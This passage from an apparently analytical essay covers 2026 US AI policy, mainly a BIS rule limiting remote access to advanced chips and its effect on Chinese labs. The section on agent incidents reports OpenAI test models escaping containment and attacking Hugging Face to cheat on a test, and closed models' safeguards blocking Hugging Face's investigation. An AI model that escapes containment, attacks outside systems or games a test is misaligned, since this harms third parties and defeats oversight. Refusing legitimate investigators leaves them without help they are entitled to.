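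Voluntary arrangements continued in the autumn with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra and the accord of 29 September. A staged release is weak evidence of government pressure, because a developer may have its own reasons to start with a few customers. But it does suggest that speed was still not the only consideration after K3's release.

### Agent incidents and the persistence of limits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with their safeguards switched off when the models escaped the isolated system meant to contain them. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The incident showed that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, could attack a real company without any human intending it. Other developers' models were involved in similar incidents that year.

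The June executive order and the restricted release of GPT-5.6 both came before the attack on Hugging Face, so these incidents can't explain how the limits began. The incidents gave officials and critics a concrete example of an existing worry about what the models could do to computer systems.

The incidents could help explain why the limits lasted, but the framework is a poor match for them. It lets the government examine a model before release, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests, and one of them had not been released. A government responding mainly to the attack would probably set rules for how companies contain models during testing. The Center for American Progress did cite the incidents when it called on Congress to act, and pointed to two new bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

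The attack by American models on Hugging Face, an American company, also strengthened the case for open models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on its own computers. According to Uren, the model helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

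Concern about cyberattacks is still a better explanation than rivalry for why limits have persisted. A government that cared mainly about beating Moonshot would have had a reason to speed up American releases after K3, but the US government completed its review framework instead. The concern predated the incidents and probably would have sustained the framework without them. The incidents' added effect is harder to judge because the framework is secret and officials have given few reasons for its terms.

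### The November rule on overseas computing

American rules had barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent them elsewhere. In October 2023 BIS banned exports to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether the ban applied when a data centre in Malaysia kept the chips and sold their computing power to a Chinese customer. Southeast Asian countries then became among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

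BIS closed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to give companies based in China, or in about twenty other restricted countries, more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of 15,840, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H200s.

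A rough calculation shows how much training this allows. With 16-bit operations, 12 million TPP is

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.

If training uses 40% of that in practice, the cluster performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. DeepSeek's R1 was built on a model that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so repeating that training would take

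(3.3 × 10²⁴) / (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about four months. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The rule therefore leaves room for small training runs and for serving customers, but not for training a new flagship at a single site. It also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a company can't get around the limit by splitting one large job between them.

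The licence requirement can apply to chips that are already installed. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later rents them above the limit to a Chinese developer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters have to ask about the data centre's customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a licence when an intermediary uses the chips to train or supply a model for a covered company. Without this provision, Moonshot could have paid a foreign company to train a model and send it the weights.

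BIS also began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Like the June order against Anthropic, the rule treats remote access as covered by export law, contrary to BIS's earlier advice. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out this history. BIS now says that its 2023 wording already prohibited remote access services. A company that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably challenge that claim in court.

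### What prompted the rule

The November rule is plausibly linked to Kimi K3. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using GB300 chips in Thailand, and the rule restricted both overseas computing and exports to Thailand. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July, so some of the officials who reacted to K3 probably helped shape the rule.

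But BIS issued the rule four months after the launch, and only the week after Huang resigned over his ties to a businesswoman. She had once run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the government suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed also served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, which is the practice the rule restricts. Huang's resignation was short-lived, but the scandal helped supporters of tighter controls by weakening their most prominent opponent.

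BIS could hardly have drafted 132 pages in the week after Huang resigned, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. K3 may have affected the content more than the timing, by giving officials in July a specific example of what Chinese developers could do with rented chips. Xi's September visit could also explain part of the delay. But the gap in the rules had existed since 2023, and BIS had been seeking power over remote access anyway, so a similar rule might have followed without K3.

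### The effect on Z.ai and Moonshot

Reuters reported in late November that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The rule had barely taken effect by then, so it can't have caused the delay, though it could lengthen it. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation.

Moonshot, which depends more on overseas data centres, had reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It was looking for capacity in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Moonshot can't avoid the rule by using a large cluster in Europe, since the limit applies worldwide, but European capacity might be useful for smaller jobs, or if BIS grants licences.

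BIS can still do so. According to VOA, its guidance of 1 December gave some operators already serving Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, with BIS deciding case by case. Until it decides, the predicted delays are estimates by unnamed people who assume a complete loss of access. A developer that wants licences, or sympathy at home, also has a reason to make the damage sound serious.

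The rule might help Chinese chipmakers in the longer run. Z.ai and DeepSeek were already working with Huawei to train on its processors, and Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems could sustain long training runs. Chan expected the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to later controls. In that case the rule's effect would be temporary, and how long it lasted would depend on Huawei.

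If the gap between American and Chinese models were wider, adversaries would have to wait longer for an equivalent, which would weaken the argument that limiting access to American models protects little. Controls on a rival's computing power can widen that gap and so make domestic limits easier to defend. But if officials had kept the limits partly out of fear of helping China, the controls can also make them feel secure enough to loosen those limits.

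### Coordination as a third response

A government can also try to agree with a rival that both will be careful, instead of racing or restricting it. In the earlier example of two governments that share the harm from unsafe models, each gains by loosening its limits alone, but both do better if neither loosens than if both do. Leading AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. President Trump rejected it, and competition with China was one of his reasons for resisting new rules.

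The executives were partly asking the government to solve a problem they couldn't solve alone, because a company that slows down by itself loses customers to companies that don't. A shared pause would protect its position, and would also keep smaller competitors from catching up if they had to pause too. This commercial benefit gives outsiders a reason to examine the terms closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

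The United States and China also opened a dialogue on AI that autumn. Talks don't limit any model by themselves, and they can make a government less willing to restrict the other side's companies. Washington, for example, was cautious about using the Entity List before Xi's visit. Coordination with Beijing may therefore have loosened policy towards Chinese developers without changing the limits on American ones.

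Beijing had its own reasons to restrict some releases. In July it was reportedly considering export controls on new open-weight models, and Ball said he was surprised that it still let companies publish models as good as K3. Uren argued that a government so concerned with control would not put up for long with powerful hacking tools whose safeguards anyone could remove. If China kept its best weights private, limits on American models would offer more protection, because an adversary could no longer download a model nearly as good as the restricted ones.

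The two governments could check an agreement about open weights fairly easily, since a developer can't publish a model in secret. An agreement to slow training would be much harder to check, because training happens inside private data centres and the developer may not reveal the result for months. The November rule might eventually help with part of this by making overseas data centres keep records of who uses large clusters. But only the American side gets those records, and China is unlikely to treat a rule aimed at its companies as a basis for trust.
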